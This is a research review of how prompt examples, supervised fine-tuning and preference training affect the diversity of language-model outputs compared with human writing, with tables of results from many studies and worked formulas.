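Copying narrows the output when the model keeps imitating the same few examples. If it imitated a different example each time, its texts would be about as varied as the examples.

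### Three examples and a hundred outputs

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested whether a fixed set of examples narrows a model's output. They used 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and generated 100 outputs per prompt. The prompt contained a description of the task, three examples, or both. These are the average numbers of different valid outputs, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families:

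| Models | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Post-trained | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Examples widened the output of all three kinds of model, even though all 100 outputs were generated with the same examples. For the base models, much of the gain came from understanding the task better, since fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid without examples. Better understanding explains less of the gain for the post-trained models. More than 70% of their outputs were already valid, so higher validity alone could have multiplied the count by about 1.4 at most, but the count rose 1.8-fold.

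Even with examples, the post-trained models produced only about half as many different valid outputs as the base models. The last row shows that more training can change this. For that row, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on sequences of varied outputs for the same task, to train them to produce variety. All these counts treat outputs as different if even one character differs, and there are no human answers for comparison.

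Copying from the examples reduced variety in one experiment in *BARE*, a study of synthetic training data by Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025). They gave a base Llama model and its post-trained version three examples per prompt. The base model's emails, forum messages and maths problems were more varied than the post-trained model's, but its programming questions were less varied (an average embedding similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389 for the post-trained model) because it repeated phrases from the examples. The model used to judge quality also rated these questions as more realistic because of the copied phrases, so checking texts individually can reward copying.

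More examples can also bring a model's average style closer to that of people. Blanco, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *SLURG*, had a model write forum comments about the war in Ukraine and measured the share of words that occurred only once in a sentence. This share rose from 0.762 without examples to 0.852 with the largest set of examples, close to the 0.872 and 0.887 of real comments from two forums. Sentence length may explain part of the rise, because short sentences repeat fewer words. But student raters found the comments written with the most examples less realistic than those written with fewer.

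### Does post-training make examples less effective?

Sorensen and colleagues also gave each model several example outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and measured the probability it assigned to the next real output. In 117 of 144 comparisons on free text, the post-trained model did worse than its base version, and it did better in only two. Post-training caused no such general decline on ordinary tests of ability, where examples mainly cue a task the model has already learned.

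The probabilities don't show how much the examples helped, because every measurement came after at least one example. A post-trained model that starts with worse predictions could score badly even if it learns just as much from the examples. The counts of valid outputs are better evidence because they include a condition without examples.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create preferences too strong for examples to override. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested a related idea by controlling the training themselves. They steered the models with a written principle, such as an instruction to put individual freedom first, and not with example texts. The experiment used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values:

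1. The researchers trained a model to prefer one side, such as individualism over collectivism. They did this for both sides of six such divisions, which made 12 training runs per model.
2. At several points during training, they asked new questions without mentioning either side, to find the model's default.
3. They then told the model to answer according to one side, and repeated this for the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.
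4. They also asked which answer matched each side, to see whether the model could still recognise it.

During fine-tuning on example answers, the three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They were easy to steer towards the other side at first, but this became steadily harder. Preference training on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama had similar effects. When the models answered in their own words, the loss of steerability appeared later in training.

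By the end of its fine-tuning, Llama could barely follow or recognise the opposing side. A little extra training on recognition alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may have helped.

This training was deliberately one-sided, so we can infer little about commercial models from the size of the loss. But the experiment shows that post-training can weaken a model's response to the prompt as well as change its default. No one has yet tested whether the same training weakens the effect of example texts.

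### Imitating individual writers

If a model can imitate whoever wrote its examples, examples from many people should produce varied texts. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with texts by 400 ordinary writers. For each text, the model received a summary of the content and five other texts by the same person. The researchers then used a classifier trained on human writing to guess the author. The table shows how often the right person was among its top five guesses, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the imitator:

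| Texts | Real texts | Imitations with five examples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Emails | 80% | 60% | 29% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 36% | 19% |
| Blog posts | 96% | 44% | 20% |

Examples made the authors easier to tell apart in all four kinds of text, so they widened the differences between authors. But the imitations remained much less distinctive than real emails, forum posts and blog posts. The news scores are high even without examples because journalists tend to cover their own topics, which the summary reveals.

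Wang and colleagues also tested different ways of selecting the examples, with three models. Choosing five texts on the same topic as the target reduced the classifier's success rate on emails from 69% to 36%. They suggest that examples on a single topic show too little of a writer's stylistic range. Choosing texts close to the target's length raised its success rate only from 69% to 71%, and the imitations matched the writers they imitated less often on a separate measure of style. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

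The models ran at temperature 0, so the study covers differences between writers but not variation among several answers to the same prompt. Its tests also don't show whether output length followed example length.

### The same examples or new ones each time

Researchers who generate a large dataset can use the same examples in every prompt or draw new ones at random for each text. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) warn that thousands of outputs from one prompt could be very repetitive without randomised examples, but they don't test this.

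A simple model shows why the choice could matter. Suppose the lengths of human texts have a standard deviation of 100 words. A model aims for the average length of the examples in its prompt, and chance adds a standard deviation of 20 words. Its outputs would then have these standard deviations:

| Examples per prompt | Same examples every time | New random examples every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 words | 102 words |
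| 3 | 20 words | 61 words |
| 10 | 20 words | 37 words |

Drawing examples at random restores the human spread in length only when each prompt contains one example. With more examples, their average length varies less from prompt to prompt, so the output narrows again. If a model had such a strong recency bias that it copied only the length of the last example, the standard deviation would stay at 102 words however many examples the prompt contained.

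Zhu and colleagues compared a fixed set of three examples with new random examples for GPT-4o. The random examples made emails more varied, lowering their average similarity from 0.574 to 0.511, but raised the similarity of maths problems from 0.427 to 0.463. Asking for several texts in one response had a larger effect, reducing similarity to 0.363 for emails and 0.347 for maths problems. The comparison covers only one model and two kinds of text, and the researchers don't report how similar the real emails were to one another, or the real maths problems.

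### When the whole corpus is in the prompt

A few examples may be too small a sample to show the full range of human texts. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) tested this by putting all its source texts in the prompt. It used weather reports because the real range of weather is known.

They took daily weather records from 2016 for ten cities and sorted each day by temperature, sky, wind and precipitation, with four categories for each. GPT-5-mini then wrote reports for 30 days per city, following the recorded conditions. These 300 reports were the source corpus. The researchers compared several ways of generating new reports with the same model:

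- **City only:** The prompt named the city and asked the model to choose realistic conditions.
- **Whole corpus:** The prompt also contained all 300 reports, labelled by city. It asked for a new report from the same range of weather and warned against describing a stereotypical day.
- **Mine, Sample, Render:** The model compared the source reports and listed the features that varied ("mine"). A separate program drew a combination of features according to how often they occurred together in the corpus ("sample"). The model then wrote a report with exactly that combination ("render").

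As a control, the researchers also drew combinations from the original weather categories instead of the ones the model had found. Each method produced 300 reports per city. GPT-5-mini labelled the conditions in each report, and they compared these labels with the real weather of 2017. Coverage is the share of the combinations in a city's 2017 weather that appeared in at least one report. Divergence measures how far the frequencies in the reports were from the real ones, and lower is better.

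| Method | Divergence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| City only | 0.484 | 21% |
| Whole corpus in the prompt | 0.342 | 24% |
| Mine, Sample, Render | 0.203 | 68% |
| Control with the original categories | 0.166 | 83% |

Putting the corpus in the prompt reduced divergence about half as much as Mine, Sample, Render did, but it raised coverage by only 3 percentage points, compared with 47. Coverage counts a combination that occurred on one day as much as one that occurred on 100 days. The examples therefore seem to have improved the balance among common kinds of weather without bringing back many of the rare ones.

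No method could be expected to reach 100%. With only 300 reports per city, even a perfect sampler would have about a 44% chance of missing a combination that occurred on one day of the year. The mining step also lost some detail, producing no separate category for windy days although 24 of the 300 source reports were meant to describe them.

The experiment didn't test the simpler alternative of putting one randomly chosen report in each prompt. It also used only GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might make better use of 300 reports.

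### Writing a variant and choosing one

GPT-5-mini wrote reports about unusual weather whenever the prompt specified those conditions. When the prompt left the conditions open, it kept writing about typical ones, such as hot weather in Phoenix. A model can therefore be able to produce a kind of text but still produce it less often than it occurs in reality.

The choice is difficult because each request is separate. If 5% of real days in a city are foggy, about one report in 20 should describe fog, but the model has no access to its other reports, so it would have to choose fog at random with a 5% chance each time. Examples can show that fog occurs, and even how often, without making the model choose it at that rate. In Mine, Sample, Render, a conventional random number generator makes the choice, and the model only has to write the text.

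Triaridis and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated chatbot users, using Mehri and colleagues' test. They extracted features of user behaviour from 600 real coding conversations, then gave each simulated user a random combination of those features. For comparison, they gave the simulator either the user's goal alone or the goal and a persona from an existing collection. Coverage here is the share of clusters of real behaviour that contained at least one simulated user.

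| Simulator | Divergence, goal only | Divergence, persona | Divergence, sampled features | Coverage, goal only | Coverage, sampled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 30% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 40% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 46% | 56% |

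Personas slightly increased the divergence for four of the five models and barely changed it for Kimi K2.6, whereas Azad and Baten found that personas usually made creative texts more varied. A persona describes who a user is, but not whether that person writes terse messages or rejects the first answer. The sampled features describe such behaviour directly. GPT-5-mini gained much less from these features than the other models did, so the benefit also depends on how well a model follows them.

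These divergences aren't comparable with the ones Mehri and colleagues reported, because the original descriptions of users' goals weren't public and Triaridis and colleagues had to reconstruct them. Triaridis and colleagues also didn't test a prompt containing the real conversations, so only the weather experiment compares sampled features with examples.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each generated ten web pages for each of 100 sites, using the site's text and images. Sampled design features raised GPT-5.5's average Vendi Score for page structure from 2.16 to 3.96 when the features came from 10,000 simple synthetic pages, and to 3.27 when they came from 484 more realistic ones. Kimi K2.6's score rose from 2.43 to 3.84 and 3.27, respectively. The highest possible score is 10, but there were no sets of human-made pages for the same content, so it isn't clear what score would match human variety.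 The simple synthetic pages produced the higher scores, which shows that more variety doesn't necessarily mean more realistic variety.

### Do outputs follow the length of the examples?

Few experiments measure how examples affect the length of a model's output. *GRAD* (2025), a study of reasoning tasks, compared short worked examples that a model wrote for each question with examples retrieved from a collection. With the short examples, answers were more concise and fewer reached the 256-token limit. The two kinds of example also differed in content, so the length of the examples may not be the only cause. The result also doesn't show whether the examples made answer lengths more or less varied.

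*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) suggests that models extract an output length from examples as part of the task. The researchers transferred part of a model's internal state from a task of repeating a word to a task that specified the number of repetitions. The transfer worked every time when both tasks called for the same number of tokens, and never when the second called for three or four repetitions. They conclude that the internal state specifies the exact number of output tokens, but the state may only carry the rule "write the word twice", which would give the same result. Either way, these tasks call for answers of a few words, which are very different from an email whose length the writer can choose.

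A model's output doesn't always match the length of the examples in its prompt. In the study by Hussain and Nielbo, GPT-5.2 was given real search queries but wrote queries about three times as long, perhaps because the instruction to make each query clear on its own had more effect than the examples.

A direct test would vary only the lengths of the examples and keep their topics and the instructions the same. It would compare fixed sets of examples with newly drawn random sets, and measure the spread of the output lengths as well as their average.

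## Does supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations cause it?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the model's weights, which examples in a prompt do not. If the demonstrations share a length, a layout or a way of opening, the model may repeat those features in all its answers.

For each demonstration, training adjusts the model to lower this loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the demonstration's *t*-th token. Over a large dataset, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 90% of the demonstrations open with a heading, the best-fitting model opens 90% of its answers with one, even if only 10% of people would.

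Demonstrations from a few sources can teach a model one house style. For example, a developer might give all its writers the same style guide, or have one model write every answer. Prompts on thousands of topics don't necessarily add any variety of style. Datasets also often have only one demonstration per prompt, so the model being trained has to infer from similar prompts how much answers vary.

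### Demonstrations written by other models

Developers increasingly have another model, called the teacher, write the demonstrations. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models answer the prompts in Dolly, the set of instructions with human-written replies. These are the answer lengths in tokens for people and four of the models, with ratios calculated from them:

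| Writer | Mean | Median | SD | SD ratio | CV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5 | 44 | 128.7 | | |
| GPT-4o | 216.5 | 164 | 178.8 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 307.8 | 228 | 248.8 | 1.93 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 258.7 | 227 | 194.2 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300.9 | 113 | 341.3 | 2.65 | 0.69 |

All 12 models' answers varied more than human ones in absolute length (SD ratio above 1), but less relative to their average length (CV ratio between 0.46 and 0.69). A limit of 1,024 tokens on the models' answers may have reduced their spread somewhat. These answers are possible training data, so their lengths don't show how long a fine-tuned model's own answers would be.

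Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, which were already assistants, on answers from people, from one model or from four models. They measured perplexity on new human answers, where lower values mean better predictions, and how much the wording varied across the model's own answers. These are the results for the 70B model, with a range where teachers of different sizes gave different results:

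| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity on human answers | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 58.4 |
| One model | 5.71–6.88 | 55.1–57.2 |
| Four models | 4.42–5.11 | 56.2–61.7 |
| People | 3.68 | 61.5 |

Using four teachers instead of one improved both results at every teacher size. But the 8B model's wording was slightly less varied with four teachers (53.0) than with one (53.7), and least varied with human data (52.1). Differences in how varied the meaning was were not significant for either model.

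The single teacher was also always a Llama model, so the comparison mixes the effect of having one source with the effect of training a model on text much like its own. Using a single teacher from another family would separate the two effects.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 13 Olmo 3 models from different stages of training, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programming, maths and stories. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the researchers used four measures of variety:

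- **Wording:** the number of different word sequences, adjusted for the amount of text
- **Meaning:** the mean embedding distance between answers
- **Logic:** how strongly answers contradict one another, according to a classifier
- **Effective number of answers:** the Vendi Score, calculated from the same embeddings

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, drawn from more sources, including several GPT models. The researchers removed any reasoning before comparing the answers.

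After SFT, variety of meaning averaged 62% below the base model's level in the Think line and 38% below it in the Instruct line. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT, kept 93% of its variety. They also improved much less. They solved 50–61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 92% for the Think model after SFT, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of the variety probably survived because training had changed these models so little.

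The averages also hide a large difference between tasks. These are some of the mean embedding distances:

| Task | Base model | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Questions about contested values | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Requests from real chatbot users | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 |
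| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 |

On the four most open-ended tasks (the first three in the table and a set of general instructions), the average loss was 60% for Think and 56% for Instruct. On the other 11, it was 63% and 31%. The broader data therefore made little difference in the kinds of writing where uniformity is easiest to notice, possibly because different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, as the Hivemind studies found, so using more teachers adds little variety.

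The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, so it wasn't a separate test of broader data. Its second round of fine-tuning raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. SFT can therefore widen the output of a model that earlier SFT has narrowed, but this result doesn't show how much variety the base model would have lost with the broader data alone. The two datasets differed in content as well as in the number of sources.

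Wording often became more varied during SFT while meaning became less varied. For stories, the Think model's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while its Vendi Score for meaning fell from 6.9 to 2.9 out of a possible 16. Some of the rise in the wording score may come from the base model repeating itself, because the researchers ran it at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0. The stories contradicted each other almost as much as before, but the contradiction measure can't distinguish different plots or viewpoints from inconsistency.

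#### Answering without written reasoning

Written reasoning might narrow the answers by leading the model to the same conclusion every time. To test this, the researchers gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. They conclude that this restored no variety, and that the narrowing is therefore in the trained model and not in the format of its answers.

Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries:

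| Summaries of | Base model | Think after SFT | Same model, no reasoning | Preferred to reference summary, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 32% → 20% |
| News, several sentences | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 97% → 56% |
| News, one sentence | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 96% → 78% |

The longer news summaries regained most of their lost variety, but they also became much worse, so errors may account for much of that gain. For stories, the distance rose only from 0.240 to 0.266, still less than half the base model's 0.540.

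#### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A base model's answers can vary because many of them are wrong, and losing that variety is an improvement. On six tasks with answers that a program can check, the study therefore calculated the mean distance among all answers and among only the correct ones. The genuine narrowing is the part of the loss that remains among correct answers:

share of genuine narrowing = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

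For three of the tasks, the distances for the Think line give these shares:

| Task | All answers, base → SFT | Correct answers, base → SFT | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 0.349 → 0.191 | 0.333 → 0.180 | 97% |
| Grade-school maths | 0.172 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.060 | 68% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.081 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 66% |

The paper's own summary gives lower shares of 83% for instructions, 57–64% for maths and 38% for MBPP. Its figure for HumanEval, another programming test, is below 10%. The base model's HumanEval answers had a mean distance of 0.411 overall but only 0.123 among correct programs, so most of its variety came from incorrect programs. The split is also imprecise because it can use only prompts with at least two correct answers, and the base model may have produced those mainly on easier prompts.

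Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't split the loss this way. After SFT, the Think model's stories were more alike but also better, with a judge model preferring them to the base model's 97% of the time.

All these losses are relative to the base model, not to human texts. A base model often produces off-task text and may vary more than people do, so a loss of 62% doesn't mean that the outputs vary 62% less than human answers. The four measures also don't cover the spread of lengths or layouts.

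### Changing the loss

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) argue in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ordinary SFT reduces variety because the model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgets some of what it learned as a base model.

Alpaca is a set of instructions whose answers all came from one OpenAI model. After six models were fine-tuned on it, answers to the same prompt shared more words and phrases in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories. That model had already gone through post-training, and it tried to write out reasoning even without being asked.

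The researchers then changed the loss to counter each problem. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where *p* is the model's probability for the right token and γ is a positive number. With γ at 2, a token that the model predicts with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.01, while one at 10% gets 0.81, so rare patterns count for more. An earlier method, GEM, limits forgetting by keeping the model from becoming too confident. Their own method, TOFU, combines the two. These are the results for OLMo-2-13B on short open-ended prompts:

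| Training | Overlap (lower is more varied) | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |

TOFU avoided about three quarters of the increase in overlap but slightly reduced quality. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) also changes the loss to encourage variety, and reports better maths results after later reinforcement learning.

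More variety isn't necessarily closer to human variety, though. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to fitting a sharpened version of the model's probabilities to the data. If training ran until the fit was perfect, the unsharpened probabilities would be more even than the data. If the demonstrations were already as varied as human writing, the model's outputs could then be more varied than human writing.

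### Can fine-tuning match human variety?

Klypa and Cherednichenko call the loss of variety an inherent characteristic of standard SFT. Skobelev and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the direction depends on the model and the data. Their argument starts from the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. With *p* for the probabilities in the population that supplies the training data and *q* for the model's, the expected collision ratio for a single token is:

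expected R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

The bias *b* is the model's average probability for each option, over many repeated training runs, minus the population's. The three terms are:

- **Variance:** how much the model's probabilities differ between training runs, added up over the options
- **Squared bias:** Σ b²
- **Alignment:** 2 Σ p × b

Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they always push towards narrowing. Alignment is positive if the model gives too much probability to options that are already common, and negative if it gives too much to rare ones. Suppose 70% of people open an answer with plain text and 30% with a heading, so C(p) is 0.58:

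| Model's probabilities (plain text / heading) | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 in half the training runs, 60/40 in the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Always 90/10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| Always 50/50 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the model is right on average but still slightly too uniform, because each run has random errors. In the last row, the negative alignment outweighs the squared bias, so the model is over-dispersed.

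Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the population's answers than the population's own probabilities would. For the 90/10 model above, the divergence is 0.154, so the gap can't exceed 0.39, and the actual gap is 0.24.

The proof uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality. Each collision probability is an average, over pairs of answers, of a similarity between 0 and 1. The two averages therefore can't differ by more than the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability given to any event) between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. That divergence is twice the divergence for single answers,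 so the averages differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

SFT lowers the same KL divergence, because its expected loss equals that divergence plus a constant. So as the model fits the population better, its collision probability must approach the population's.

For long texts, however, the limit is too loose to be useful because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 400-token answer has a total divergence of 4, which gives a limit of 2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theory guarantees little about essays or emails unless the fit is extremely close.

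#### Surveys and programs

In tests on two artificial languages with known probabilities, 20,000 small models produced both narrowing and over-dispersion. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four larger models on real answers to three social surveys. Each prompt described a person's demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. They measured how often two of the model's answers matched and compared this with how often two people in that group agreed.

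Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. The table shows the medians for the US General Social Survey, and for the programming test on problems that the researchers could measure both before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Survey, before | Survey, after | Programs, before | Programs, after |
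|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.00 | 1.035 | 0.971 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 1.01 | 1.637 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.844 | 1.003 |

With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling back to near 1.

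A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers in the wrong proportions, since swapping "agree" and "disagree" wouldn't change the ratio. The researchers also measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human ones. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning, and between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data.

The survey result is strong evidence that ordinary SFT can teach a realistic spread of answers, even with few examples per question. The General Social Survey test had 376 questions, so 3,000 examples is about eight per question. But every answer was a single letter, and the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, though some tests used answers from new respondents.

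The programming test covers longer outputs, and its ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning. All four medians moved closer to 1 afterwards, though Gemma 2's went from slightly above 1 to slightly below. The comparison includes only programs with valid syntax. Only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's programs qualified before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards, so its starting ratio describes a small and perhaps unusual part of its output.

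### Why more data can narrow or widen

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that a model's stories became less varied as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. In both this study and the survey study, more examples brought the model closer to its data, but the effect on variety differed because the datasets did. The survey data came from the people whose variety the model was supposed to match. Springer and colleagues used Tulu 3, a general set of demonstrations whose content they argue is less varied than the base model's training text.

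They also tested this explanation directly. From a collection of labelled short stories, they selected training sets of about 200,000 stories each, divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model's stories varied more in topic when the training set did. A similar test with 8, 12 or 23 kinds of persona gave the same pattern.

SFT therefore causes narrowing when the demonstrations vary less than the texts people would write, but it can widen a model's output when the data are more varied than that output. This also fits the Olmo 3 results, where two teachers narrowed the output and broader data then restored some variety. But the evidence for full recovery comes from survey answers and short programs. Nobody has yet used many human answers to each request to show the same for the lengths and layouts of emails or essays.

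### Keeping the base model's range of content

Collecting such data is expensive, so Springer and colleagues tried to preserve the variety that a base model already has. They treat writing as two choices, what to write about and how to write it:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Here *z* is a short description of the content, *R* is the probability of choosing it for prompt *x*, and *Q* is the probability of text *y* given that choice. Ordinary SFT changes both *R* and *Q*. Their method, annotation-anchored training, tries to change only *Q*:

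1. Before the base model's training, another model adds tags to each passage for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned. The base model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, each demonstration has tags between the prompt and the answer. The loss leaves the tags out, so the model learns how to write an answer that fits them, but not which tags to choose.
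3. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then an answer that follows them.

Mine, Sample, Render leaves such choices to a separate program, while here the model draws the tags from its own probabilities.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as its genre and location, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which closed about 85% of the gap. The new method's average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same as that of ordinary SFT (62.3% and 62.4%).

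The full benefit required both training on tags early and generating them before answering. When the 2.5B model answered without generating tags first, entropy fell to 7.01. In the 1B model, adding tags only at the SFT stage gave 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. Developers therefore can't get the full benefit by adding tags to a finished base model.

The tags describe content and leave out length and layout. A model could choose a different topic for every story and still write them all as five paragraphs of similar length. Tags for length or layout might help, but the experiments didn't include any.

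## Do preference training and reinforcement learning cause it?

Adding human demonstrations to supervised fine-tuning can bring a model closer to human variety. Preference training and reinforcement learning are instead meant to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the most human-like mix of answers isn't necessarily the highest-scoring one. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data doesn't remove narrowing caused by this objective.

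Raters, or the reward models trained to predict their choices, may give higher scores to certain kinds of text, which could cause this narrowing. The training method could also cause it by concentrating probability on the top-scoring answers, even when raters barely prefer them.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Verbalized Sampling, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. They cite psychological research in which people liked and trusted text more when it was familiar and easy to process.

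To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. As a measure of typicality, they took each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. They then estimated how much typicality added to the helpfulness score:

score = true quality + α × typicality

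The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07. The standard model of preferences, called Bradley-Terry, helps to interpret these numbers:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B are equally good, but A's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as B's, raters would choose A about 64% of the time with α at 0.57.

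Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, so α may partly measure a preference for clarity.

### Length, lists, bold type and emojis

An earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), examined preferences for particular forms, using about 50,000 conversations in which users had compared two chatbots' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, the averages were 325 and 239.

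Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so these averages don't prove a bias. To test the effect of formatting, the researchers took answers with a feature such as bold type, removed only that feature, and had each judge compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
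|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% |
| Zephyr (model trained with DPO) | 38% | 50% | 27% |

Most of the judges preferred bold type, but they disagreed about emojis. In the preference datasets, people also favoured bold type and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold type from very little data. The researchers trained one on about 72,000 comparisons without lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added comparisons that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, that share rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold type raised the choice of bold from 57.5% to 88%.

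They then used these reward models to train Llama 3 models, which began to use more bold type and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the model's new answers during training, as in the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, than when it scored one fixed set of answers. The researchers suggest that a model can raise its score more easily by adding formatting than by improving the content.

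These results show a shift in format. Such a shift narrows the range of layouts only when nearly all the answers share the same formatting feature. Similarly, a preference for long answers does not necessarily narrow the range of lengths.

### Newer reward models

Some reward models no longer prefer long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a long version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long.

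An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A penalty for padding can be reasonable, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness.

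Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They also found that reward models score text higher or lower when it resembles the style of particular language models, and this bias was harder to remove. This style bias could matter for uniformity, because rewarding one model's style would push other models towards it.

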